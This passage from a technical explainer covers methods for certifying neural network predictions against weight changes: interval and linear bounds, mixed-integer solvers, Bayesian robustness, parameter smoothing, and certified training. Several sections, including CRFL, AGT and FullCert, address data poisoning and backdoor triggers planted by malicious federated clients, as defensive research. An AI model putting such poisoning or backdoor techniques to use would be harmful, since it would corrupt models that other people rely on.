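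Their tests with changed inputs show that linear bounds can greatly improve on IBP, but that the benefit depends heavily on the network. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to classify the sentiment of sentences, without training it for robustness. When an attacker could replace one word with a synonym, IBP verified 0.6% of the test sentences, while linear bounds verified 65%. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, neither method verified more than 0.6%. When they trained Transformers to be easy to verify, the two methods verified almost the same share of sentences, 76.9% and 77.3%. IBP's looseness is therefore a smaller problem for networks trained with such bounds in mind, but this doesn't help a company that wants to certify a network it has already trained.

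The library can also save time by using IBP to bound the hidden neurons and running the backward pass only from the output. The computation is then proportional to that of an ordinary forward pass multiplied by the number of classes.

### Writing the forward pass as an optimisation problem

CROWN and auto_LiRPA use one lower and one upper linear bound for each operation. An optimisation solver can use several at once, and it can also represent ReLUs and products exactly. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues encode networks with variable weights in this way. To certify one prediction, the solver minimises the margin over one rival class at a time, subject to

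yₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ and zₖ = ReLU(yₖ)

for every hidden layer k. The weights, pre-activations and activations are all variables.

A standard way to encode a ReLU is the big-M formulation. It gives each neuron a switch s, which must be 0 or 1, and uses a constant M that is at least as large as any possible value of |y|. The constraints are

z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ y + M(1 − s) and z ≤ Ms.

If s = 1, the first and third constraints force z to equal y. If s = 0, the second and fourth force z to be 0. M must be large enough that the constraints don't exclude any network that can occur, or the result would be unsound.

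From the second layer on, the equation for yₖ contains products of unknown weights and unknown activations. The solver can keep these products exact, or replace each one with a new variable that satisfies the four McCormick inequalities. It can also restrict the switches to 0 or 1, or let them take any value from 0 to 1. These two choices give four kinds of optimisation problem.

| Type of program | ReLU switches | Products | Result |
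|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Anything from 0 to 1 | McCormick inequalities | Lower bound, in polynomial time |
| Quadratically constrained | Anything from 0 to 1 | Exact | Lower bound, but hard to compute |
| Mixed-integer linear | 0 or 1 | McCormick inequalities | Lower bound, but hard to compute |
| Mixed-integer quadratically constrained | 0 or 1 | Exact | True minimum, usually the hardest to compute |

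The linear program can improve on CROWN. In the example with |y|, it keeps both z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y for each ReLU, and it finds the exact range [0.5, 3.5] if the constraints use each neuron's own limits. But linear programs grow quickly with network size. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, comparing two classes involves 10,200 products of unknowns, which require 40,800 McCormick inequalities.

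If the unknown weights can take only a few values, a mixed-integer linear program can be exact, using variables that must be 0 or 1 to represent the choice of value. The McCormick inequalities have no error for these variables because they are always at one of their limits. BFAVerifier's exact solver represents flipped bits this way.

Solvers also accept constraints that link weights together. Suppose v₁₁ and v₂₁, the small network's two last-layer weights on h₁, must stay equal, but every weight can move by up to 0.1. The terms in h₁ then cancel, and the smallest margin is 1.3 × 1.7 = 2.21. IBP treats the two weights as independent and guarantees only 1.95. A linear program that includes the constraint but has separate variables for the two products guarantees 2.15. It falls short of 2.21 because, when both weights and h₁ equal 1, the McCormick inequalities allow one product to be 0.97 and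 the other 1.03, although both products should be 1.

### Branch and bound

A solver can remove this remaining error by branch and bound. It first solves a relaxation, such as the linear program, over the whole parameter set. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the network cannot predict the rival class and the solver can stop. Otherwise it splits the problem into parts and solves a relaxation of each. It can split on a ReLU by setting its switch to 0 in one part and 1 in the other, or on a weight by dividing its range in two. It discards every part with a positive lower bound and keeps splitting the rest.

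In the example with linked weights, splitting their shared range at 1 gives two parts, [0.9, 1] and [1, 1.1]. Each part is half as wide as the original range, so the McCormick error halves and the lower bound rises from 2.15 to 2.18. Halving each part again raises it to 2.195. The bound approaches the true minimum of 2.21 as the parts get smaller. But with many uncertain weights and ReLUs, the number of parts can grow exponentially.

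Meanwhile, the solver searches for actual weight vectors with small margins. If it finds one with a negative margin, those weights change the prediction, so no certificate is possible. This is an advantage over IBP and CROWN, where a failure to certify could mean either that the prediction is fragile or that the bound is loose.

A solver that runs out of time still provides a sound bound, which is the smallest of the parts' lower bounds. This bound holds for every network in the parameter set because the parts together cover the set, and no network has a margin below the lower bound of a part that contains it. In the example, stopping after the first split would give a bound of 2.18. The smallest margin among the networks found so far is not a safe substitute, because a part that the solver has not finished exploring may contain a worse network. Solvers usually allow small numerical errors,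 so a lower bound only just above zero needs a separate check.

The time this takes depends heavily on the ranges the solver starts with. Suppose a pre-activation y lies in [−1, 3], and the encoding uses these limits in place of M. If the switch can take any value from 0 to 1, the largest z allowed at y = 0 is 0.75, the same as CROWN's upper line, although the correct value is 0. This limit rises to 1.875 if the only known range is [−3, 5], and to 50 with a single constant M = 100 and no other limit on z. McCormick inequalities also become looser as the ranges widen. The solver has to split more often when the relaxations are loose, but a neuron whose range excludes zero needs no switch.

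Sosnin and colleagues computed their starting ranges with interval arithmetic. They suggest tightening these ranges by using optimisation to find each neuron's smallest and largest possible values before solving the full problem. This adds two optimisation problems per neuron, but it can save time overall if it settles many of the switches.

### Choosing a method

With one hidden layer, a known input and weights that vary independently within a box, the direct form of IBP gives exact bounds, so no solver can improve on them. Tighter bounds then require a smaller parameter set, such as one that restricts how the weights vary together.

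In deeper networks, CROWN is worth trying first when the weight changes are small enough that most coefficients have a definite sign. Running IBP as well adds little computation, and one can keep the tighter result for each bound. If the changes are large, CROWN may stop at most of the neurons and tighten the bounds only slightly despite the extra computation.

Whether a tighter method is practical also depends on how often the bound must be computed. An analysis of training has to bound the network's outputs for every example at every step, so a method that takes hundreds of times longer than IBP may be impractical. Checking a finished network takes only one calculation per prediction, and Sosnin and colleagues note that tighter methods can strengthen the guarantees at that stage. Tighter methods cannot make up for a weight box that is much too large.

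A linear program is useful when the parameter set is a polytope, or when CROWN's bound is slightly too loose to certify an important prediction. It also suits convolutional layers, because a single variable can represent a weight that the layer uses in many places, whereas IBP treats each use as independent. The McCormick inequalities still lose some of the information about this sharing, as they did in the example with linked weights.

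Exact solvers are most practical for small networks, for larger networks with only a few uncertain weights, and when someone needs an example of weights that change the prediction. BFAVerifier (2025) is an example of the second case because only one parameter is uncertain at a time. When every weight in a deep network is uncertain, the solver must handle a product of unknowns for almost every connection after the first layer. It may then reach its time limit while its lower bound is still negative, which leaves the prediction uncertified.

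## What can be guaranteed when the weights are random?

The methods so far look for the worst weights in a bounded set, but normally distributed weights are unbounded. We can still compute a lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn network predicts a particular class. If many random networks vote on the class, we can also prove that a small shift in their distribution will not change the winner.

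### Bayesian neural networks

Bayesian training starts with a distribution over the weights that seem plausible beforehand, then shifts probability towards weights that fit the training data. The result is called the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference usually gives each weight an independent normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo represents the posterior with a finite list of weight vectors.

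Wicker and colleagues study two properties of these networks. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. For a single input, it can be the probability that the drawn network predicts a particular class. A Bayesian neural network classifies an input by averaging the class probabilities over the posterior and choosing the class with the highest average. Decision robustness means that this choice is acceptable for every input in the region.

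A prediction can have one property without the other. Suppose there are two classes, and 40% of the networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99 while the other 60% give it 0.45. The average probability is 0.67, so the combined prediction is class 1, even though most of the networks predict class 2.

### Adding up safe boxes

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues introduced a way to compute a lower limit on the probability that a random network is safe:

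1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it that extends a chosen number of standard deviations in each direction.
3. Bound the outputs over the box with interval or linear bounds, and keep the box if every network in it gives an acceptable output.
4. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes.

The sum is a valid lower limit if the boxes don't overlap, because every network inside them is safe. If they do overlap, the calculation must subtract the probability it has counted twice. For independent normal weights, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight,

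Φ((uᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ) − Φ((lᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits for weight i, μᵢ and sᵢ are its mean and standard deviation, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose each of the small network's eight weights has its nominal value as its mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The network predicts class 1 if every weight is less than 0.286, or 2.86 standard deviations, from its mean. Each weight falls within this range with probability 0.9957, and all eight do so with probability 0.9957⁸, or 96.6%, so at least that share of the random networks predict class 1. The true figure is above 99.999%, because most of the networks with larger changes in some weights also predict class 1.

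The same approach gives an upper limit on the probability that a network is safe. If the boxes in which every network fails have a total probability of 2%, the probability that a network is safe is at most 98%.

For decision robustness, the calculation multiplies each box's probability by the lowest probability that any network in the box gives the chosen class. The sum of these products is a lower limit on the average probability of that class, with weights outside the boxes counted as contributing zero. In the small network, a box of 2.5 standard deviations holds 90.5% of the posterior. The margin inside it is at least 0.375, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.593 for class 1. The average is then at least 0.905 × 0.593 = 0.536, which guarantees that the decision is class 1 because there are only two classes and the average is above 0.5. The larger box from the previous calculation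 can't guarantee this, because the margin inside it can fall almost to zero, which lowers the limit to 0.966 × 0.5 = 0.483.

These limits hold with certainty for the distribution used in the calculation, but they don't show how well that distribution approximates the true posterior. If Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has produced a finite list of weight vectors, one can run every network on the list on a fixed input, so no boxes are needed.

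### Why the boxes hold so little of the posterior

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain why boxes of a fixed width cover little of the posterior in large networks. A range of three standard deviations either side of the mean contains a single normal weight 99.7% of the time, but all of 1,000 independent weights fall within their ranges only about 7% of the time. Covering most of the posterior would take exponentially many boxes. With 1,000 weights, a box of the same width around a random draw holds even less of the probability than one around the mean, about 10⁻¹⁵ on average.

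A wider box is more likely to contain all the weights. With a million weights, a box that extends 5.3 standard deviations either side of the mean contains them all about 90% of the time. But the certificate then has to cover networks in which every weight moves 5.3 standard deviations in the most harmful direction. Suppose two classes each have 1,000 last-layer weights with standard deviation s, and all the hidden values equal 1. Random changes to these weights mostly cancel, so the gap between the logits typically moves by about 45s, whereas the box allows it to move by 10,600s.

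Batten and colleagues also found an error in the code behind the 2020 results. The code combined the boxes' ranges for each weight separately, then multiplied the probabilities of the combined ranges. Suppose there are two weights, each equally likely to be low or high. One safe box contains the networks where both are low, and another those where both are high. Together they hold 0.25 + 0.25 = 50% of the probability. The faulty calculation gives (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 100%, because it includes networks with one low and one high weight, which nobody has checked. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the 2020 paper had reported a limit within 5% of an estimate from random sampling. With the code corrected, the average limit for a network of this size was 22%.

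Their own methods start with a small box around each sampled weight vector and enlarge it until the check fails. One version grows the box equally in all directions. The other uses the gradient to extend the box further on the sides where changes seem to help the prediction, which lets it include probability that a symmetric box would miss. In the small network, six of the eight weights can each move in one direction without harming the prediction. Removing the box's limits on those sides raises the guaranteed probability from 96.6% to 97.9%.

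The table shows the average lower bound on the probability of a correct prediction. The input change is how much each pixel could vary in addition to the weights.

| Network | Input change | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 128 neurons | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, two layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
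| MNIST, two layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | None | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The CIFAR-10 test varied only the weights in the last three layers. The network's accuracy was 72%, so misclassified images account for part of the shortfall. The choice of box mattered a great deal for some images. On one, gradient guidance raised the limit from 36.5% to 97.8%.

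Some figures in a 2023 preprint by Wicker and colleagues also look doubtful. They divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and reported that in 74% of them, over 98% of the posterior was safe. They described the networks as having about 5,000 parameters, and used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of its centre. By the product formula, five such boxes hold less than 10⁻²⁶ of the probability.

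Their later experiments suggest that training matters as much as the choice of boxes. On MNIST, ordinary training gave low limits for a network with 100 hidden neurons, even when each pixel could change by only 0.001. Training designed for robustness gave useful limits for changes of up to 0.1. For chest X-rays, they obtained useful limits on the combined decision at 128 × 128 pixels, but the limits weakened as the resolution increased.

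### Estimating the probability by sampling

For a single fixed input, one can instead draw networks at random from the posterior and count their predictions. Suppose 1,000 such networks all predict class 1. If a share f of the posterior predicted something else, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.1% when f is 0.69%. We can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.3% of the posterior predicts class 1.

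This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it works as well for a billion weights as for eight. However, the sample may be misleading. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the procedure gives a false limit at most once in 1,000 uses on average. Wicker and colleagues' boxes avoid this risk but give much lower limits in large networks. Sampling also becomes harder when the input can vary, because each sampled network then needs its own verification.

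### Voting over noisy copies

Parameter smoothing uses random weights to make a prediction more stable. It makes many copies of one trained network, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in each copy, and predicts the class with the most votes. Xie, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *CRFL* (2021), adapting a method that adds noise to the input.

To see why the vote is stable, suppose the original weights move a Euclidean distance d. The noisy copies then come from the same normal distribution with its centre moved by d. Let p be the predicted class's share of the votes before the move, and q the largest share of any other class.

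We don't know which weight vectors vote for the predicted class, so we assume the arrangement that loses the most votes. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this happens when a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates those vectors from the rest. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre to give the class a share of p, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Moving the centre towards it by d reduces the share to

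Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The same argument shows that a rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ). The predicted class therefore keeps its lead if

d < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

*Position* (2025) gives the same formula for noise on the input. With vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 0.23.

The formula does not involve the network's layers, so the radius does not shrink with depth as the norm and interval bounds do. However, a one-sided vote is hard to get. In a network with a million weights, noise of 0.1 on each weight has a total length of about 100. The prediction must stay the same under nearly all random changes of that length before the vote can guarantee stability against a worst-case change of length 0.23, which is only about 0.00023 per weight if spread evenly.

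The guarantee covers the majority vote of many noisy copies of the network, not the prediction of the nominal network. Suppose a network predicts class 1 when one particular weight lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and class 2 otherwise. If the weight's nominal value is 0, the nominal network predicts class 1. But after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the weight stays in that range in only 38% of the copies, so the vote picks class 2. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the vote as the prediction, which means running many copies of the network for each input.

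The certificate covers changes made to the weights before the noise is added, such as those caused by poisoned training data. It no longer applies if a hardware fault later alters the stored copies, because the fault can affect each copy differently.

### How many votes are needed

The radius depends on the exact vote shares, which one can only estimate from a finite number of copies. Xie and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. With M copies and an error tolerance of α, it lowers the leading class's observed share, and raises the runner-up's, by

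√(ln(1/α)/(2M)).

They use 1,000 copies and a tolerance of 0.001, so the adjustment is 0.059. Even a unanimous vote then guarantees only that the winning prediction's share is at least 0.941 and any other's is at most 0.059. With noise of 0.1, the radius is 0.16 instead of the 0.23 in the earlier example. Guaranteeing shares of 0.99 and 0.01 this way takes about 35,000 copies that all agree.

The direct calculation used above for 1,000 unanimous votes is a better statistical method. It guarantees a share of 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.25. In the small network, this covers changes of up to 0.087 in all eight weights at once. Interval bounds cover changes of up to 0.286, so smoothing is a poor choice for a network this small. Smoothing is a better choice when a network is too deep for useful interval bounds but still tolerates random noise.

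The error tolerance applies to each statistical limit separately. If each of 5,000 predictions relies on one limit with a tolerance of 0.001, up to five of the limits may be false on average. Dividing the tolerance by 5,000 gives 99.9% confidence that all the limits hold at once. This loosens each limit only slightly, because the adjustment depends only on the logarithm of the tolerance. For a unanimous vote, the guaranteed share falls from 0.941 to 0.912.

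### CRFL and poisoned federated training

Xie and colleagues designed CRFL for federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared network without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own examples and sends its weight changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by training on mislabeled examples that contain a trigger pattern. It can also scale up its weight changes so that they dominate the average.

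After each round of training, the server shrinks the weight vector if it is longer than a set limit ρ, then adds Gaussian noise. After the final round, it applies the limit but adds no noise. It then makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final network and classifies every input by a vote among these same copies.

The certificate needs a limit on how far an attack can move the final weights. CRFL measures the difference between two distributions of weights by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For two normal distributions with the same noise σ and centres a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2σ²). If one client attacks in a single round, the divergence between the clean and poisoned models is at most

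2(aLb/σ)² × the product over later rounds of (2Φ(ρₜ/σₜ) − 1).

Here b is the size of the change to each poisoned example, σ is the noise in the attacked round, and L limits how quickly the training gradient changes with the data. The factor a multiplies the client's weight in the average, the scale of its attack, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the share of poisoned examples in each batch. For the vote, Xie and colleagues prove that the winner stays the same if the divergence is at most

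−ln(1 − (√p − √q)²).

Combining the two gives the largest trigger that cannot change the prediction. In the default MNIST setting, one of 20 clients poisons 5% of each batch and multiplies its weight changes by 10. If the server gives all clients equal weight, the formulas certify a unanimous vote against triggers up to a length of about 2.0, compared with 0.1 for the trigger in the tests. This calculation uses the paper's value of L, which is valid for inputs of length 1 or less. The gradient is proportional to the input, so longer inputs can require a larger L, which would reduce the certified trigger length.

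The product in the first formula represents the benefit of clean training after the attack. Each factor is below 1, so enough later rounds could in theory make up for a trigger of any size. Xie and colleagues found that additional rounds did not increase the largest certified trigger, and they attributed this to numerical problems. Exact arithmetic would not help, however, because the factors are almost exactly 1 at these settings. On MNIST, ρ is more than 300 times σ after the attack, so each factor differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If σ equalled ρ, ten rounds would cut the bound to about 2% of its value, but the noise would be nearly 90 times as long as the weight vector.

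The tests covered MNIST, EMNIST (which adds handwritten letters) and a set of 1.8 million loan records. All used logistic regression, a single-layer network, because the bound on training assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. More training noise allowed the method to certify larger triggers but reduced accuracy, while the noise added for voting did little harm. The certified size fell with more attackers, more poisoned data or stronger scaling. It rose with more clients, each of which then had less influence, and rose greatly when the server used an averaging method that gives less weight to unusual clients.

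The certificate also has a gap between its two halves. The training bound compares the distributions of weights over all the noise that training might add, but the server takes its votes around the weights from one training run. A small divergence between these distributions doesn't guarantee a small distance in that run. Strictly, the votes should come from repeated training runs, or the bound should apply to the run that produced the network.

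The 2025 paper *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* studies a classifier that takes a vote over both noisy inputs and random weights. The paper links the classifier's certified radius to the spectral norms of the weights, but the radius applies to changes in the input, so it does not certify a prediction against changed weights.

### Why close distributions give similar predictions

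The bound on the vote works for any network because a prediction depends only on the input and the weights. For a fixed input, the weight vectors that make the network predict class 1 form a set. If two distributions give nearly the same probability to every set of weight vectors, they give nearly the same probability to this one, however complicated its shape. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the principle that applying the same function to two random quantities cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart.

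The certified radius still depends on how one measures the closeness of two distributions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set. If the total variation is t, each class's vote share can change by at most t, so the winner keeps its lead when its share p and the runner-up's share q satisfy p − q > 2t. With vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the three measures give different radii.

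| Measure of closeness | Certified distance between the weights |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.13 |
| KL divergence | 0.18 |
| Exact comparison of the normal distributions | 0.23 |

The exact comparison gives the largest radius, but it requires normal distributions with the same noise. The other two also work when training produces a distribution with no simple formula.

Differential privacy uses another measure. Two distributions P and Q are (ε, δ)-close if, for every set of outcomes, the probability under either one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Changing one person's data in a differentially private training procedure produces distributions that are close in this sense. If the vote shares under P are p and q, the winner is the same under Q whenever

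e^(−ε)(p − δ) > e^ε q + δ.

When δ is very small, ε can be as large as about 2.3 if the shares are 0.99 and 0.01, but only about 0.35 if they are 0.6 and 0.3.

Certified unlearning applies the same idea to deletion requests. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) require the weights after deletion to be (ε, δ)-close to those from a procedure that never used the deleted data. The simplest way is to shrink the weight vector to a fixed length and add enough noise to hide any difference. With a length of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on every weight needs a standard deviation of 9.7, which would usually ruin the network. Their method instead adds noise over many steps of further training on the remaining data. It also limits the size of each gradient, so the guarantee doesn't require a convex loss and can cover deep networks.

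This kind of closeness limits how often predictions differ, but it does not certify any single network. Suppose that 1% of the networks trained without the deleted data would misclassify a scan. With an ε of 1 and a very small δ, at most about 2.7% of the networks after unlearning would misclassify it. A hospital may still receive one of these networks, and its prediction may differ from that of the network that full retraining would have produced. Certifying that the prediction stays the same requires a vote over the random networks. CRFL can produce more networks for the vote with little computation by adding noise to the finished weights, but the unlearning procedure would need a separate run of the noisy training for each one.

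## How do bounds on training lead to a certificate for one prediction?

Most of the methods so far start from a set that contains every weight vector that could occur. When the uncertainty comes from the training data, a method must first compute that set. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) does this by training with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. It converts a limit on how the data may change into a range for each example's gradient, then uses those ranges to compute a weight box. Bounds on the network's output over that box can then guarantee the predicted class.

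### One training step with ranges

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. Training starts from some initial weights and works through the examples in groups called batches. For each example in a batch, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It averages these gradients over the batch and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

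new weight = old weight − α × average gradient,

where α is the learning rate.

Sosnin and colleagues replace every quantity in this calculation with a range. The weight box starts with zero width because the initial weights are known. Each step then has four parts:

1. Pass each example forward through the network, using the current weight box, to get ranges for the activations and logits.
2. Work backwards from the logits to get a range for the example's gradient.
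3. Combine these ranges into a range for the average gradient that allows for every permitted change to the batch.
4. Update the box. Each weight's new lower limit is its old lower limit minus α times the highest average gradient. Its new upper limit is its old upper limit minus α times the lowest.

The forward pass uses IBP or CROWN. The backward pass applies interval arithmetic to backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. It begins with the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For the usual classification loss, this is the probability the network assigns to that class, minus 1 if the class is the example's label. Multiplying by the ranges of the weights carries the derivative back one layer. A ReLU multiplies the derivative by 1 if its pre-activation must be positive, by 0 if it must be negative, and by the range [0, 1] if it could be either.

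The gradient for a weight is the derivative of the loss at the neuron the weight feeds, times the activation the weight multiplies. If the derivative lies in [−0.5, −0.3] and the activation in [1.7, 2.3], the gradient lies in [−1.15, −0.51]. Sosnin and colleagues also considered linear bounds for the backward pass, but intervals gave tighter bounds. With intervals throughout, AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

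### Removed, altered and replaced examples

The range for the average gradient depends on what someone may do to the data. Suppose a batch of five examples gives gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 for one weight, and someone may remove at most one example. The average of all five is 4. Removing the 1 gives the highest possible average, 19/4 = 4.75, and removing the 10 gives the lowest, 10/4 = 2.5. If someone may remove up to n examples, AGT drops the n smallest gradients to find the highest average and the n largest to find the lowest.

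After the first step the weights are uncertain, so each gradient is a range. AGT computes the highest possible average from the upper limits of these ranges and the lowest from the lower limits. If each of the five gradients could be up to 0.5 higher or lower, the average would lie between 2 and 5.25.

If someone may instead alter up to n examples within stated limits, AGT computes two ranges for each example's gradient. One assumes the example is unchanged, and the other also covers every permitted alteration. The difference between their upper limits is the most that altering the example could add to the sum. AGT adds the n largest differences to the sum of the unaltered upper limits, then divides by the batch size to get an upper limit on the average gradient. In the batch above, suppose that altering an example can change its gradient by at most a fifth. The example with gradient 10 can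 change the most, by 2, so altering one example can move the average by at most 2/5 = 0.4. The average therefore lies between 3.6 and 4.4.

Replacing an example with an arbitrary new one has no such limit, because an extreme input can produce a gradient of any size. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip the gradients, setting any entry above a chosen value κ to κ and any entry below −κ to −κ. With κ = 5, the gradients in the batch become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and average 3. Replacing the example whose gradient is 1 with one whose gradient is 5 raises the average to 3.8. Replacing the example whose gradient is 5 with one whose gradient is −5 lowers the average to 1.

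The nominal network must be trained with the same clipping, or the certificate will apply to a different training procedure. Here, clipping moves the nominal average from 4 to 3. A smaller κ gives a narrower range but distorts more of the gradients. One replacement can move the average by at most 2κ divided by the batch size, so larger batches make the box narrower. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

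AGT applies these rules to each weight separately, which loses some precision. Suppose the same five examples give gradients of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for a second weight. Removing the last example lowers the first weight's average to 2.5 but raises the second's to 4.75. The box also contains networks trained with both averages at 2.5, even though no single removal can produce that combination.

AGT also applies the full budget to each batch. If n = 1 and there are ten batches, the box covers the removal of one example from each. The guarantee for the whole dataset still covers only one removal, because two removed examples might come from the same batch.

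### From the weight box to the predicted class

Let M(D′) be the weights that training produces from a dataset D′, and let m(θ) be the margin of the nominally predicted class, as before. Suppose that the set Θ contains M(D′) for every allowed dataset D′. Then

the smallest m(M(D′)) over all allowed D′ ≥ the smallest m(θ) over all θ in Θ.

For any allowed dataset D′, the weights M(D′) belong to Θ, so their margin is at least the smallest margin in Θ. If that smallest margin is positive, no allowed change to the data can change the prediction.

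Sosnin and colleagues state the theorem for any measure of harm. The worst harm over Θ is at least as great as the worst harm any allowed dataset can cause. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* uses AGT's boxes in this more general way to bound the loss on individual examples.

The theorem requires a set that contains every possible result of training. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) show that AGT's final box is such a set. The initial box contains the starting weights, which are the same for every dataset. If the box before a step contains the weights from every allowed dataset, the computed range contains every possible average gradient, so the updated box contains all the new weights. The same reasoning applies at every training step.

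For example, suppose that a single update with α = 0.1 produced the small network's weights, and that the five examples gave gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 for each of the eight weights. Training on all five examples lowers each weight by 0.4. If at most one example is removed, the decrease is between 0.25 and 0.475. Each final weight therefore lies between 0.075 below its nominal value and 0.15 above it.

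For the input (2, 1), this box gives hidden values in [0.775, 1.45] and [1.775, 2.45]. The difference between the two classes' weights lies in [−0.225, 0.225] for h₁ and in [1.275, 1.725] for h₂. The smallest margin over the box is

−0.225 × 1.45 + 1.275 × 1.775 = 1.94.

The network would therefore still predict class 1 if training had left out any one of the five examples.

### What the certificate assumes

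AGT fixes the starting weights, the order of the data, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. Its certificate compares the trained network with the networks that the same settings would have produced from changed data. Retraining from different random weights could change the prediction even if the data stayed the same.

This restriction matters for deletion requests. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a company could keep using its network until it has received more than n requests, as long as AGT certifies every prediction as stable under n removals. But their calculation assumes that each deleted example leaves a gap in its batch and the other examples stay in place. A company that reshuffles the remaining data into new batches might get weights outside the box. Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT could relax these assumptions, for example by starting training from a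 box of initial weights instead of a single point, but this would take more computation and loosen the bounds.

The certificate also applies only within the change budget. For example, a guarantee against ten altered examples does not cover eleven, and one against changes of 0.01 per pixel does not cover changes of 0.02. Within the budget, the certificate holds even if the attacker knows the network, the data and the order of training.

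Some certificates include a step that holds only with high probability. Suppose an attacker corrupts 100 examples, and training assigns the examples at random to ten fixed batches of equal size. Each batch receives ten corrupted examples on average, and the probability that no batch receives more than 25 is about 99.996%. A box that allows 25 changes per batch therefore covers this attack with that probability. If the attacker can choose the batches, the same box covers only 25 changes in the whole dataset.

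The probability that any step in the chain fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If a vote with an error tolerance of 0.1% certifies the prediction in the example above, the probability that either step fails is at most about 0.104%.

### Backdoors and changed test inputs

A certificate against backdoors has to cover every weight vector in the box and every permitted version of the test input, including those with the trigger. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) was the first certifier to give such guarantees with certainty. It passes intervals through training, then passes the resulting weight box and a range of test inputs through the network together. FullCert lets every training input change slightly, whereas AGT can limit the number of altered examples.

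Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on Two-Moons, a set of points arranged in two interleaved half-circles. When every coordinate of every training and test point could change by up to 0.001, the certified accuracy was 75%. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, the certified accuracy was 60% when each pixel could change by up to 0.0001. Both figures were higher when training began from a network that had already learned from 100 clean examples, but this requires knowing that those examples are clean. The software uses ordinary rounding instead of directed rounding, so its guarantees are not strictly proven, although Lorenz and colleagues expect the errors to be negligible.

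### Why the boxes grow during training

The interval version of a training step subtracts a range of gradients from a range of weights as if the two were unrelated. But the gradient depends on the weight, and this dependence often brings different starting weights closer together.

Take a model with one weight w, a fixed target y and the loss ½(w − y)². The gradient is w − y, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is

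w − 0.1(w − y) = 0.9w + 0.1y.

Each step shrinks the range of possible values of w by 10%, but interval subtraction widens the computed range by 10%. After 20 steps, a range that started with width 1 has a true width of 0.12 and a computed width of 6.7.

Lorenz and colleagues identify this as a basic limit on certified training with intervals, since the width of a box can only stay the same or grow. They also note that once the box contains the best weights, the range of possible updates may include steps away from them. The computed ranges can then diverge even if ordinary training would converge on every allowed dataset. Taking fewer steps helps. On Two-Moons with changes of up to 0.01, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 increased FullCert's certified accuracy from 71% to 75%, probably because training needed fewer steps.

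*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids the subtraction problem by using an optimisation solver. The method, first called BiCert, encodes the forward pass, the gradients and the update for one training step in a single program. The same variable represents the old weight wherever it appears, so the program gives the correct 10% reduction in the example above. The solver finds the smallest and largest possible new value of each weight by solving two optimisation problems. Only the resulting box passes to the next step. Once training ends, the solver minimises the difference between each pair of logits over the final box.

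Lorenz and colleagues compared three methods on Two-Moons, allowing every training point to change but keeping the test inputs fixed. The table shows the average certified accuracy.

| Largest change per coordinate | FullCert | AGT | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |

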